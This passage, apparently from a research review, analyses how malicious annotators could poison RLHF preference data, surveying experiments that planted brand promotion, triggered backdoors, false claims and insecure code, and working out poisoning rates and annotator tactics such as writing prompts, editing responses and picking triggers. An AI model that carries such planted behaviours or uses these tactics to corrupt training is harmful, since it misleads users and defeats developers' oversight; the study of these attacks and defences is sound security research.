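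Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the policy by Best-of-N sampling, also called rejection sampling. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt and trained the next version of the policy on the top-ranked response to each. They repeated this three times without changing the reward model. The table shows six of the 24 combinations of dataset, subject and sentiment. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which the top-ranked response mentioned the subject with the intended sentiment.

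| Data, subject and sentiment | After fine-tuning | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, Coca-Cola, positive | 7.9 | 55.5 | 97.4 | 99.9 |
| Anthropic, refugees, positive | 3.1 | 20.2 | 78.6 | 99.7 |
| Anthropic, Planned Parenthood, negative | 2.4 | 10.9 | 43.2 | 75.2 |
| Reddit, Pfizer, negative | 9.7 | 19.0 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Reddit, Coca-Cola, positive | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
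| Reddit, Shell, negative | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

In 18 of the 24 combinations, the percentage trended upward and reached at least 10% after three iterations. Negative mentions were generally harder to instil.

Growth can be so fast because best-of-N selection can amplify behavior that the policy already shows. Suppose each response has a 2.3% chance of containing the mention, and the reward model always prefers responses that do. At least one of the 32 responses will contain it 52% of the time, so about half of the next version's training examples will too. If the chance is only 0.01%, the share is 0.3%, because the mention seldom appears in any of the 32 responses.

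Fine-tuning on the rewrites gave the policy that habit. An annotator who only chooses between the policy's own responses cannot do this, so the most relevant test would pair a poisoned reward model with a clean policy, but Baumgärtner and colleagues did not run that test. In their experiments, the attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model produced the target more than 5.3% of the time. They inferred that an attacker who poisoned only the reward model would probably need the clean policy to exceed that rate. The attack can also succeed from a lower rate, at least when the attacker has poisoned both models. On the Anthropic data, positive mentions of refugees rose from 3.1% to 99.7%.

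Baumgärtner and colleagues examined the reverse case, a poisoned policy with a clean reward model. Corrupting more than one stage of training, as Sanderson and colleagues also do, becomes harder if the stages draw on separate data. To estimate how much separate data would help, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among responses from the poisoned run. After fine-tuning and after the first iteration, it chose few responses with the target mention, although the policy produced some. It began to choose them only when most of the available responses contained the mention. This was a simulation, and they did not train a policy on the clean model's choices. If they had, the mention might never have become common enough for the clean model to choose it.

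Results from one model may not carry over to another. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied a single attack to 21 models. They modified 3% of Anthropic's comparisons by adding a trigger to the prompt and having GPT-4o-mini work a chosen subject into the preferred response, then trained each model with DPO. They measured how much more often the attacked model mentioned the subject on triggered prompts than a clean model did, and averaged the increase over four subjects.

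| Model | Average increase in mentions (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 81.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.7 |

The increase also varied by subject, and on Llama 3 8B it was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla. Larger models were not reliably safer. In a later version of their paper, which covers 22 models, Fu and colleagues report that the effect of size differs between model families. Even successive releases such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 responded differently, so a poisoning rate that works on one round's model may fail on the next round's.

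A model can learn to rank a response higher and still not write anything like it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapts Fu and colleagues' training setup to make a model express a negative opinion when a certain topic comes up, with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. The attack success rate rose on both models tested, but the learned preference carried over only partly to the text they generated. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap between a reward model that ranks harmful responses higher and a policy that writes them.

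Most annotators only choose between responses, so an experiment that lets the attacker write them usually gives the attacker too much power. But Llama 3's annotators could also edit the response they chose, and for a pipeline like that, Best-of-Venom and PoisonBench are more realistic than experiments that only swap labels.

### Powers that the experiments leave out

In other ways, these attackers are weaker than a real annotator. Rando and Tramèr point out that they could not easily tailor prompts to the model under attack, because the dataset already contained the prompts and responses. An annotator who talks to the current policy can see how it responds and rephrase a request until one response shows the target behaviour and the other does not. Anthropic asked its harmlessness workers to provoke bad behaviour, so a malicious worker's prompts would have looked like everyone else's.

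The experiments also give the attacker a single attempt, with no chance to examine the trained model and then decide what to corrupt next. An annotator employed for several rounds could try the trigger on each new version and concentrate on the targets that were working. These experiments can't show how few false labels such an attacker would need, which remains a theoretical question.

Repeating the same attack in every round would not necessarily help the attacker, because someone who falsifies 1% of the labels in each of ten equal rounds has falsified only 1% of the total. If Rando and Tramèr are right that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of exposures, the attacker would gain more by adapting the attack to each new model than by repeating it.

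Collecting preferences over many rounds also gives honest annotators more chances to correct the model. Rando and Tramèr found that their policies sometimes degenerated into badly formatted or useless text. They suggest that running RLHF iteratively might have prevented this because people would have rated that text poorly. In Best-of-Venom, half of the responses on some runs promoted Coca-Cola after one iteration. Annotators comparing new responses would almost certainly have noticed this, but no new labels were collected for the reward model. A backdoor would be harder for annotators to correct because they would see the behaviour only if they happened to use the trigger.

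Some of these differences would raise the poisoning rate a hired annotator needs and others would lower it, so none of the published rates is a reliable upper or lower bound on what the annotator would need. The table lists the powers the attacker is assumed to have in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the attacker changes | Who wrote the responses | How the attacker picks comparisons | Main result | Compared with a hired annotator |
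|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompt and label | An early Anthropic model | At random in the main runs | 0.5% corrupts the reward model; about 5% needed after PPO | Realistic if annotators write prompts; too weak because the attacker cannot tailor them to the policy |
| Wang and colleagues | Label only | Already in a public safety dataset | By searching all 330,000 comparisons | At 5%, longer answers on 73% of prompts, against 57% for random flips | Realistic change to the data; search too generous |
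| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds whole comparisons | PaLM 2 for the poison; Anthropic's models or Reddit users for the rest | Adds rewrites to randomly chosen prompts | At 1–5%, 18 of 24 attacks succeed after three iterations | Too generous unless annotators can edit responses |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompt and label | An early Anthropic model | At random, or by ranking the whole dataset with a clean model | On Llama 2 7B, a selected 0.5% matches a random 4% | Ranking too generous, especially when the policy keeps changing |
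| Fu and colleagues | Prompt and preferred response | GPT-4o-mini for the poison; Anthropic's models for the rest | Spread at random through the data | At 3%, average increase in mentions ranges from under 1 to 82 points | Too generous unless annotators can edit responses |

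## What a malicious annotator can target when the current model writes the responses

An annotator who just chooses between two responses can reward only what the policy has written. Honest training has the same limit. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference learning on fresh samples as "constrained by what the learner actually produces" and better at reshaping existing behaviour than at adding new kinds. How much this limits an attacker depends mainly on how often the policy already shows the target behaviour.

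### How often a mixed pair appears

Suppose the policy shows the target behaviour with probability $p$, and the two responses are independent samples. The first response shows it and the second doesn't with probability $p(1-p)$, and the reverse is equally likely, so

$$P(\text{mixed pair}) = 2p(1-p).$$

The table applies this to an attacker who labels responses to 10,000 prompts. The last two columns give the expected number of prompts for which a larger set of samples contains at least one response with the behaviour and at least one without. For $K$ samples, the probability of this for each prompt is $1-(1-p)^K-p^K$.

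| How often the policy shows the behaviour | Mixed pairs with 2 samples | Mixed sets with 4 samples | Mixed sets with 16 samples |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 20 | 40 | 159 |
| 1% | 198 | 394 | 1,485 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 3,438 | 8,147 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8,750 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 3,438 | 8,147 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 40 | 159 |

Honest annotators also need mixed pairs to vote against a behaviour. Once the policy shows the behaviour 99.9% of the time, 10,000 honest labels include only about 20 such pairs. On the same prompts, the attacker and the honest annotators see mixed pairs at the same rate, so a high $p$ doesn't change the balance of votes between them. But it leaves very few votes of either kind, so voting out a behaviour the policy almost always shows is as hard as voting in one it almost never shows.

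The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every prompt. In practice it varies, which lowers the number of mixed pairs. For example, if the policy always shows a behaviour on one prompt in ten and never on the others, the average is still 10%, but the two responses to each prompt always match, so the attacker gets no mixed pairs instead of 1,800. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had the same problem when training a model on mathematics, with no attacker involved. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same problem, and skipped any problem on which the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect. This removed roughly half of the samples in each batch.

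The formula applies to behaviours that a response either shows or doesn't, such as naming a product. Other target behaviours vary by degree. Two responses almost always differ in length, so an attacker who wants longer answers, as Wang and colleagues did, can use nearly every pair.

Drawing more samples helps the attacker only if the annotator sees both responses with the target behaviour and responses without it. If the developer draws 16 responses and shows the annotator two at random, the chance of a mixed pair is still $2p(1-p)$. If a reward model chooses which responses to show, the chance depends on how it scores the target behaviour. In Anthropic's rejection sampling phase, workers saw only top-scoring responses, so a target behaviour that the reward model always ranked last would have appeared only when all of the usual 16 samples showed it. At $p$ = 50%, that happens about once in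 65,000 prompts.

Lanchantin and colleagues' method for chat training instead pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model gave the lowest scores to responses showing the target behaviour, one of them would be in the pair whenever any sample showed it. At $p$ = 0.1% and 16 samples, this would produce about 159 mixed pairs instead of 20. Their reward model also supplied the labels, but if a developer sent such pairs to human annotators, a malicious annotator would have many more useful labels to falsify.

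Comparing responses from two different models, as Meta's annotators did, can also raise the number of mixed pairs, in which only one response shows the behaviour. If one model shows the behaviour 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time, about 30% of the pairs are mixed. If both models showed it at the average rate of 15.5%, 26% of the pairs would be mixed.

### What the attacker loses and gains

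An attacker who annotates live responses instead of poisoning a published file can't introduce a claim, argument or phrase that the policy doesn't produce. This rules out most of what Baumgärtner and colleagues did, since another model wrote their promotional responses. Rare behaviours are also harder to target, because the annotator can only reward them when the policy produces them.

The annotator also can no longer see the whole dataset, though it is unclear how much this matters. Choosing which pairs to poison greatly strengthened Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacks on DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the current policy writes the responses, but with sincere labels. Its method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the score implied by the policy. On models of up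 to 7 billion parameters, this gave no consistent advantage over random pairs. Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy's own samples are already informative enough.

That result probably doesn't carry over to false labels. On a pair with a wide gap in score, a sincere label usually has little effect, while a false one has a large effect. Choosing which pairs to label could therefore help an attacker even if it doesn't help an honest developer. An annotator who can't choose the pairs can still be somewhat selective by labelling most of them honestly and falsifying only the most useful ones.

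The annotator can, however, write prompts for the model being trained. A prompt that raises the chance of the target behaviour from 0.1% to 10% produces 90 times as many pairs in which only one response shows the behaviour. While searching for such prompts, the annotator also learns where the model already behaves inconsistently.

The annotator can also repeat the same prompts after each update to see whether the false labels worked. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who adjust their poison as learning proceeds, and applies its analysis to reward learning on a public dataset of helpfulness ratings. Its reward model is a linear model on top of a fixed text encoder, and no policy writes new responses. The paper therefore covers the attacker's adaptation, but not the case where the annotator can label only what the current model writes.

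This feedback is least useful for rare behaviours. If false labels raised a behaviour's rate from 1% to 2%, the attacker would expect two examples in 100 responses instead of one, a difference that chance could easily hide. A rise from 30% to 45% would be fairly clear from the same number of responses. Even then, the attacker couldn't be sure of the cause, because honest labels and other training changes also affect the policy.

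### Three kinds of access

How far the formula binds an annotator depends on what the annotator can change.

Some malicious annotators can change only the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic case, and calculates the fewest labels an attacker must flip to produce a chosen reward function. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses label flips against DPO, and stresses that its attacker can't generate new comparisons. Both papers assume the response pairs already exist. In live collection, an annotator who can change only labels needs other people's prompts to bring up the subject and the policy to produce a mixed pair.

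Other annotators write the prompt as well as the label. They can look for prompts that bring $p$ close to 50%, where mixed pairs are most common. But the false preference then has to carry over from these unusual prompts to the ordinary ones the annotators care about.

The formula doesn't apply to annotators who can edit responses, as Llama 3's could. Training ranked the edited version above both originals, so one edit that added the target behaviour would create two mixed comparisons if neither original showed it. However, editing takes longer than choosing a response and leaves text that a reviewer can check, whereas a false label can pass for a difference of opinion.

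| Access | Example | Mixed comparisons from 10,000 prompts, if ordinary prompts give $p$ = 0.1% | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Label only | Meta's annotators judging logged conversations between users and AI characters | About 20 | Depends on other people's prompts and the policy's responses |
| Prompt and label | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Up to about 5,000 | The preference must carry over to ordinary prompts |
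| Edited responses | Llama 3's annotators | Up to 20,000 | Slow, and the edited text is open to review |

### Changing what a model says through ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user who writes prompts and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make a model state falsehoods to other users. The user can't write the responses, so this is the prompt-and-label case, with ratings in place of comparisons. A rating doesn't require a mixed pair, so the chance that the user has a response to reward is $p$ rather than $2p(1-p)$.

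Hillel and colleagues' attack relies on prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true answer or a chosen false one. The user approves the false answers and disapproves of the true ones. They aim for an even split because the false answer has to appear before the user can approve it, but training has little left to reinforce if the model already gives it every time. In their tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer to such prompts 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 47% and Zephyr 7B 68%.

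They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated responses, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary public dataset. Most runs used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from ratings of individual responses. For one target, false claims about an invented animal, they tested the model by having it choose between a false statement and a true one.

| Training data | How often the model chose the false statement |
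|---|---:|
| Before the attack | 5% |
| Ratings on the attacker's prompts | 51% |
| The same, with an ordinary question about the animal added to each prompt | 65% |
| False answers attached directly to ordinary questions | 97% |

The last row is for an attacker who can insert training examples, which a user can't do. The gap between 65% and 97% roughly measures how much the preference weakens when it carries over from contrived prompts to normal ones.

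Attacks on other targets had mixed results. In the multiple-choice test, the rate at which the model chose the false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%, though the high starting rate suggests that it was guessing on many of these questions. On open questions, attacks on facts mostly failed. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news. Hillel and colleagues had to use 10,000 examples and poison half of them to get false answers 16% of the time. An attacker who could insert examples directly got false answers to open questions 93% of the time with just 200 examples.

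Insecure code was the exception. After 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with a chosen security flaw in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than making it contradict facts it has learned. If so, how likely the model initially is to produce the target behavior on ordinary prompts still matters, even when the attacker has found special prompts that produce enough of it to reward.

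Hillel and colleagues also conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones still produced a 73% success rate. Rando and Tramèr leaned toward the opposite conclusion, but from a different comparison, in which they varied how many times PPO passed over the same data. The clean examples in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a general dataset, so they presumably contained few or no honest ratings on the attacked claims. Adding more of them tests whether unrelated feedback dilutes the attack, but doesn't show what would happen if honest users rated the same false answers.

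The attack was much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11% on the multiple-choice test and 5% on open questions. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but that seems overstated, since KTO reached 51–65% on the same data.

The study is also a simulation. A script assembled the training set from prepared true and false answers, and the researchers trained the model on it once. They didn't collect new ratings on the changed model's responses and train again. The results support the claim that someone who controls only prompts and ratings can change a model's preferences, but they provide little evidence about how many real users the attack would need or what would happen in the next round. A developer might also notice the attack, because prompts that contain the false answer look odd in a log.

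### Whether labels on fresh responses have more effect

A false label on the current policy's own response might change the policy more than the same label on an old response from another model. No study cited here measures this. Many studies compare training on fresh and old responses without an attacker, but they measure the finished model's quality, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of each label.

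Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies offline and online on four public datasets, using the same loss function for both. The offline version used the datasets' own responses. In the online version, a preference model trained on the same datasets labelled fresh samples from the policy. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies were generally better. Making the offline responses more like the starting policy's narrowed the gap.

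Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies were better at telling which response in a pair people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. Similarly, a policy trained on false labels for old text may learn to rank the target behaviour higher without producing it much more often, as happened in the BenchDoor experiments.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that fresh samples helped most when the starting model seldom wrote the best responses. When those responses were already common, training on existing data could work well. Fresh samples may not help an attacker with a rare target in the same way, because a reward model scored every sample in these experiments, which let training move towards the best responses in small steps. An attacker would have to create those steps by hand, first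 rewarding responses slightly closer to the target and then ones closer still, and would need mixed pairs at each step.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a theoretical analysis of a simplified policy that learns from labels following one consistent preference. Each update moves the policy closer to the one that training aims for, so the next batch contains more of the relevant responses. Compared with reaching 10% error, reaching 1% may take up to 100 times as many labels for a learner that keeps sampling from the original policy, but only about twice as many for the on-policy learner. However, this fast progress begins only if each batch is large enough for the original policy to produce some of the relevant responses. The paper also cites proofs that when the original policy almost never writes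 the best response, any learner may need an enormous number of samples to find it. A malicious annotator faces both problems, and also has to overcome honest annotators' labels that push the policy the other way, which the analysis doesn't include.

More recent experiments disagree about how much fresh responses help. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a fixed reward model as the judge, and varied only how often they refreshed the model that wrote the responses. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality, the trained model's win rate rose from 27% to 53% when all the responses came from the starting model, to 83% when they refreshed after every update, and to 82% when they refreshed after every ten. Slightly outdated responses therefore worked about as well as fresh ones, but that may not hold for the longer gaps in human data collection. Dividing their 1,500 updates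 into six rounds, the number Meta used for Llama 3, would mean refreshing only once every 250 updates.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy data works best depends on the model. They used one automatic judge to label both old responses from a public dataset and fresh responses from each model, then trained with DPO. The table shows the change in AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points.

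| Model | Old responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, before any preference training | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after one round on old responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, a model needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and old data from many models can supply them. In the second, it gains more from good responses of its own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A basic Mistral model improved more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own responses, but models that had already had instruction training improved more from their own.

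Whether fresh responses help also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), compared with old responses, fresh ones raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, found that offline DPO clearly improved on the starting model while online DPO barely did. It attributes the weak online result to a feedback loop that amplified the reward model's biases.

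Part of the advantage that some studies find for iterative methods may not come from fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that iterative methods usually train a separate preference model, while offline DPO doesn't. In their controlled tests, the separate model judged new responses more accurately than the DPO policy did. A policy trained only on old responses, using the separate model's judgements, performed about as well as iterative DPO. The advantage might therefore be smaller than these studies suggest when human annotators label fresh responses for DPO directly.

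False labels on old text can also do harm. Some of Fu and colleagues' attacks worked very well even though another model wrote the responses they rewarded. This counts against the claim in *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) that DPO learns almost nothing from a preferred response the reference policy would hardly ever write, because the weight on that example falls to zero. The claim also can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight.

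Once a model has had some preference training, as it usually has in later rounds of collection, a false label on a fresh response probably has more effect than one on an old response. The evidence is weaker for early rounds and for open-ended tasks such as recommendations.

### Three targets compared

The number of mixed pairs is only half of the attacker's problem, because honest annotators label mixed pairs too. Suppose they choose the response without the target behaviour with probability $q$, and the attacker supplies a share $a$ of the labels on mixed pairs and always chooses the response with it. That response then wins a share $1-q+aq$ of the labels. It wins more than half when

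$$a > \frac{q - 1/2}{q}.$$

If honest annotators reject the behaviour 88% of the time, the attacker needs 43% of the labels to reverse the preference, but only 9% if they reject it 55% of the time. A smaller share still narrows the gap in score.

**A harmful behaviour that the model almost never shows** is the hardest of the three to target. At $p$ = 0.01%, an annotator who can change only the label would see about two mixed pairs in 10,000 comparisons, and honest annotators would usually vote against the behaviour. Mixed pairs are less scarce in a static file because an older, less careful model has already written the harmful responses. In live collection, the attacker needs to edit responses or find prompts that the current model handles badly. An attacker who had also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning examples could already have made the behaviour more common. In a task like Anthropic's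 harmlessness collection, though, honest workers would also find some of the same weaknesses and label the responses correctly.

**A mild slant that the model often shows** is much easier to target. Suppose the model already recommends one phone manufacturer in 30% of its answers about phones. Then in 42% of the pairs about phones, one answer recommends that manufacturer and the other doesn't. If honest annotators only slightly prefer balanced answers, the attacker needs to control about 9% of the labels on those pairs to reverse the preference.

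The difficulty is getting enough phone questions. If one prompt in 500 is about phones, an annotator who can't write prompts would get about 20 phone questions in 10,000 comparisons, and eight or nine of those would produce mixed pairs. An annotator who writes the prompts could ask about phones every day, and so could supply a large share of the labels on phones while supplying a small share of all the labels.

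Some quality filters could make it easier for a malicious annotator to slant the model's answers. If honest annotators saw little difference between a slanted answer and a balanced one, Meta's rule of training Llama 3 only on clear preferences would have discarded most of their labels on such pairs, while keeping every label from a malicious annotator who always claimed a clear difference.

**A triggered backdoor** isn't counteracted by honest annotators' labels, because nobody else uses the trigger. But Rando and Tramèr found that adding the trigger to prompts had no effect on a model trained without poison, so in the first round it won't produce harmful responses for the attacker to prefer. The attacker therefore has to find harmful requests that the model sometimes obeys anyway, and add the trigger to them.

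The number of prompts an attacker needs depends heavily on how often the policy already refuses the attacker's requests. About 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's reward model. If the policy obeys 5% of the time, the attacker would need about 2,200 prompts to get 212 pairs in which only one response obeys. If it obeys 0.1% of the time, the attacker would need about 106,000, which is far more than one annotator is likely to write. These figures are somewhat too high, because a pair is also useful to the attacker when both responses are harmful and one is worse.

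Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, including one of a single token, and all of them corrupted the reward model. An attacker could therefore pick a trigger that hardly disturbs the policy's response.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker must control both the prompt and the label. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses. An honest annotator who received a triggered prompt would then usually choose the harmless response, which would teach the reward model to ignore the trigger.

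## What theory says about an attacker who adapts to the learner

Theorists have studied an attacker who watches how the model changes and chooses each false label accordingly. They replace the language model with a simpler learner so that they can prove how much damage the false labels do. Separate results for fixed data estimate how many labels an attacker would need to make the learner adopt a chosen policy. Both sets of proofs rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

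### An attacker who intercepts every comparison

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, gives the attacker the most power. The learner tries sequences of actions, called trajectories. For a language model, a trajectory would be a prompt and a response. The learner compares each new trajectory with a fixed baseline many times and converts its win rate into an estimated reward. If earlier comparisons already settle that reward, it requests no more comparisons.

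The attacker sees every label before the learner does, and wants the learner to adopt a target policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. If the target policy could have produced a trajectory, the attacker passes on its labels unchanged. For any other trajectory, the attacker replaces each label with a random one, drawn as if the trajectory had zero reward.

True rewards are never negative in this setting, so the target policy looks best once everything else appears to earn zero reward. The altered labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly with a different reward, so the learner has no inconsistency to detect. It is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward the labels imply, and that guarantee now leads it to the target. The proof that it ends up close to the target also seems to require that the target's own trajectories earn clearly more than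 zero. If they earned nothing, every trajectory would look equally bad, and the learner would have no basis for choosing the target.

The attacker needs to attack only a small share of trajectories because the learner increasingly exploits what it has learned. As it comes to favour the target policy, it mostly tries trajectories that the attacker leaves alone. In simulations, the number of attacked trajectories grew more slowly than the total number. However, the learner requests labels for only some trajectories, so the attacker could still have to replace a large share of the labels. The paper's upper limit on false labels equals its upper limit on all the labels the learner requests, so the proof does not rule out that the attacker has to replace nearly every label.

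The simulations use an agent that moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares, not a language model. Moving right earns the most (0.8 on average) and moving down the least (0.2). The agent learned to move right when there was no attack, but under attack it learned to move down from every square. Of the 605 combinations of square and action, 484 involve an action other than moving down, so the attacker would have to replace 80% of the labels if the agent asked about every combination equally often.

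An annotator can't replace other people's labels. In this simulation, an honest judge would prefer moving right over moving down, the baseline, 65% of the time, and the attack cuts this to 45%. An annotator who always voted against moving right would have to supply 30% of the labels on that comparison to lower it that far. An annotator who supplied 4%, the average share among Anthropic's 20 busiest workers, would lower it only to 62%.

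Yang and colleagues also propose a defence against an attacker who can falsify at most $C$ of the $m$ labels on each trajectory. The learner, which must know $C$, raises every win rate slightly, and low ones the most, so that it keeps exploring options the attacker may have made look bad. It also collects more labels per trajectory, because $C$ false labels can change a win rate by at most $C/m$.

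In the simulation, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended learner that nobody attacked. But with the paper's formulas and settings, the learner requests about 8 trillion labels per trajectory and the attacker falsifies about 5 million, or fewer than one in a million. An undefended learner would probably have withstood such a small attack too, but the simulation doesn't test an undefended learner under attack.

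Collecting more labels helps only if $C$ stays fixed. An annotator who falsifies 1% of the labels will falsify twice as many when the developer collects twice as many, so the error in the win rate stays the same.

### How much damage a limited number of false labels can do

Di, He and Gu (2024) study a setting where most labels are honest in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner receives a context (for a language model, the prompt), picks two responses, gets one label and updates its estimates before the next comparison. The adversary sees both responses and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most $C$ labels in $T$ comparisons.

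The measure of damage is regret, the total reward that the learner has lost by not always choosing the best response:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,2r^*(x_t,a_t^*) - r^*(x_t,a_t) - r^*(x_t,b_t)\,\big].$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two responses the learner picked for prompt $x_t$, and $a_t^*$ is the best response. If the best response is worth 3 and the learner picks responses worth 3 and 2, regret rises by 1. A learner that keeps improving adds less and less regret, so its average regret per comparison approaches zero.

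Di and colleagues limit the damage by weighting labels according to uncertainty. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response. When a new pair differs in ways that earlier comparisons have barely covered, a single false label could change the estimates a lot, so the algorithm gives that label less weight. It gives full weight to labels on familiar kinds of pairs. When more false labels are expected, the algorithm reduces the weights further. The drawback is that honest labels on unfamiliar pairs also lose weight.

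With these weights, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\sqrt{T} + dC}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a gap in reward into a preference probability. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than this order on every problem. The false labels therefore add a term proportional to their number, on top of the $\sqrt{T}$ term that the learner would face anyway.

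The long-run effect of that extra term depends on how $C$ grows. If we ignore $d$, $\kappa$ and constant factors, $C$ and $\sqrt{T}$ are both 100 when an attacker falsifies 1% of 10,000 labels. At 1,000,000 labels, the same 1% gives $C = 10{,}000$, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. The table divides $\sqrt{T} + C$ by $T$ to show the average regret per comparison, and includes an attacker who falsifies 100 labels and then stops.

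| Comparisons | No attack | 100 false labels in total | 1% false labels throughout |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0110 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The one-time attacker's effect on the average fades away, while the standing attacker's effect settles at a level proportional to the poisoning rate. This is a worst-case result, and a real attacker might achieve less.

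An attacker might also falsify fewer labels as training goes on. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied feedback errors that shrink over time, though they were modelling sincere users who gradually learn what they like. The total error over $T$ comparisons grows in proportion to $T^\rho$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. They prove that regret can still reach the order of $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^\rho$, whichever is larger, even if the learner knows $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.75$ and a million comparisons, $T^\rho$ is about 31,600 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, although the error in each comparison has shrunk to 3% of its original size by the end. In related problems, errors that have the same total but don't shrink give a lower bound on regret of the same order. Cheng and colleagues treat this only as a hint that timing doesn't matter, because those problems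 make different assumptions about rewards and errors.

Di and colleagues' guarantee also requires the learner to know roughly how many labels are false. If the learner plans for $\bar{C}$ false labels and there are fewer, $\bar{C}$ replaces $C$ in the bound, so overestimating makes the bound looser. If there are more, the guarantee no longer holds, and regret may grow in proportion to $T$. A general method can handle an unknown $C$, but only against an adversary who must decide before seeing which responses the learner picked, whereas an annotator sees both responses before labeling them.

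False labels do the most damage where honest people nearly always agree. The factor $1/\kappa$ is about 10 if the largest gap in reward between two responses is 2 points, and about 57 if it is 4. For the Bradley-Terry model, Di and colleagues designed a second algorithm that removes this factor from the $\sqrt{T}$ term. They couldn't remove it from the term with $C$, because the adversary can wait for pairs with a wide reward gap and flip their labels.

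Regret is a poor measure of a backdoor, because a learner could meet the best possible regret guarantee while its backdoor worked every time. Suppose the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, and the backdoor lowers the reward of each response to that prompt by 1 point. Over a million comparisons of two responses each, this adds about 200 to the regret, much less than the 1,000 allowed by a $\sqrt{T}$ bound without any attack.

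### How few labels can produce a chosen policy from fixed data

For fixed data, theorists ask how many labels an attacker must flip, or how many comparisons the attacker must add, to make the learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker can usually read the whole dataset before the attack, and adapts to that data rather than to the learner's progress.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from a reward model that adds up $n$ fixed features, with a weight for each. However many comparisons there are, their labels can influence this model in only $n$ independent ways. Many different sets of flips therefore lead to the same reward model. Some flips in an ordinary attack also cancel out, as when one pushes the weight on length up and another pushes it down. The paper expresses this as

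$$\Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O),$$

where $\Phi$ holds the difference in features for each comparison, $\theta_O$ the honest label probabilities, $\theta_A$ those under the original attack, and $\zeta$ the changes made by a cheaper attack. Any $\zeta$ that satisfies the equation, and keeps every probability between 0 and 1, produces the same reward model. A standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds the smallest one.

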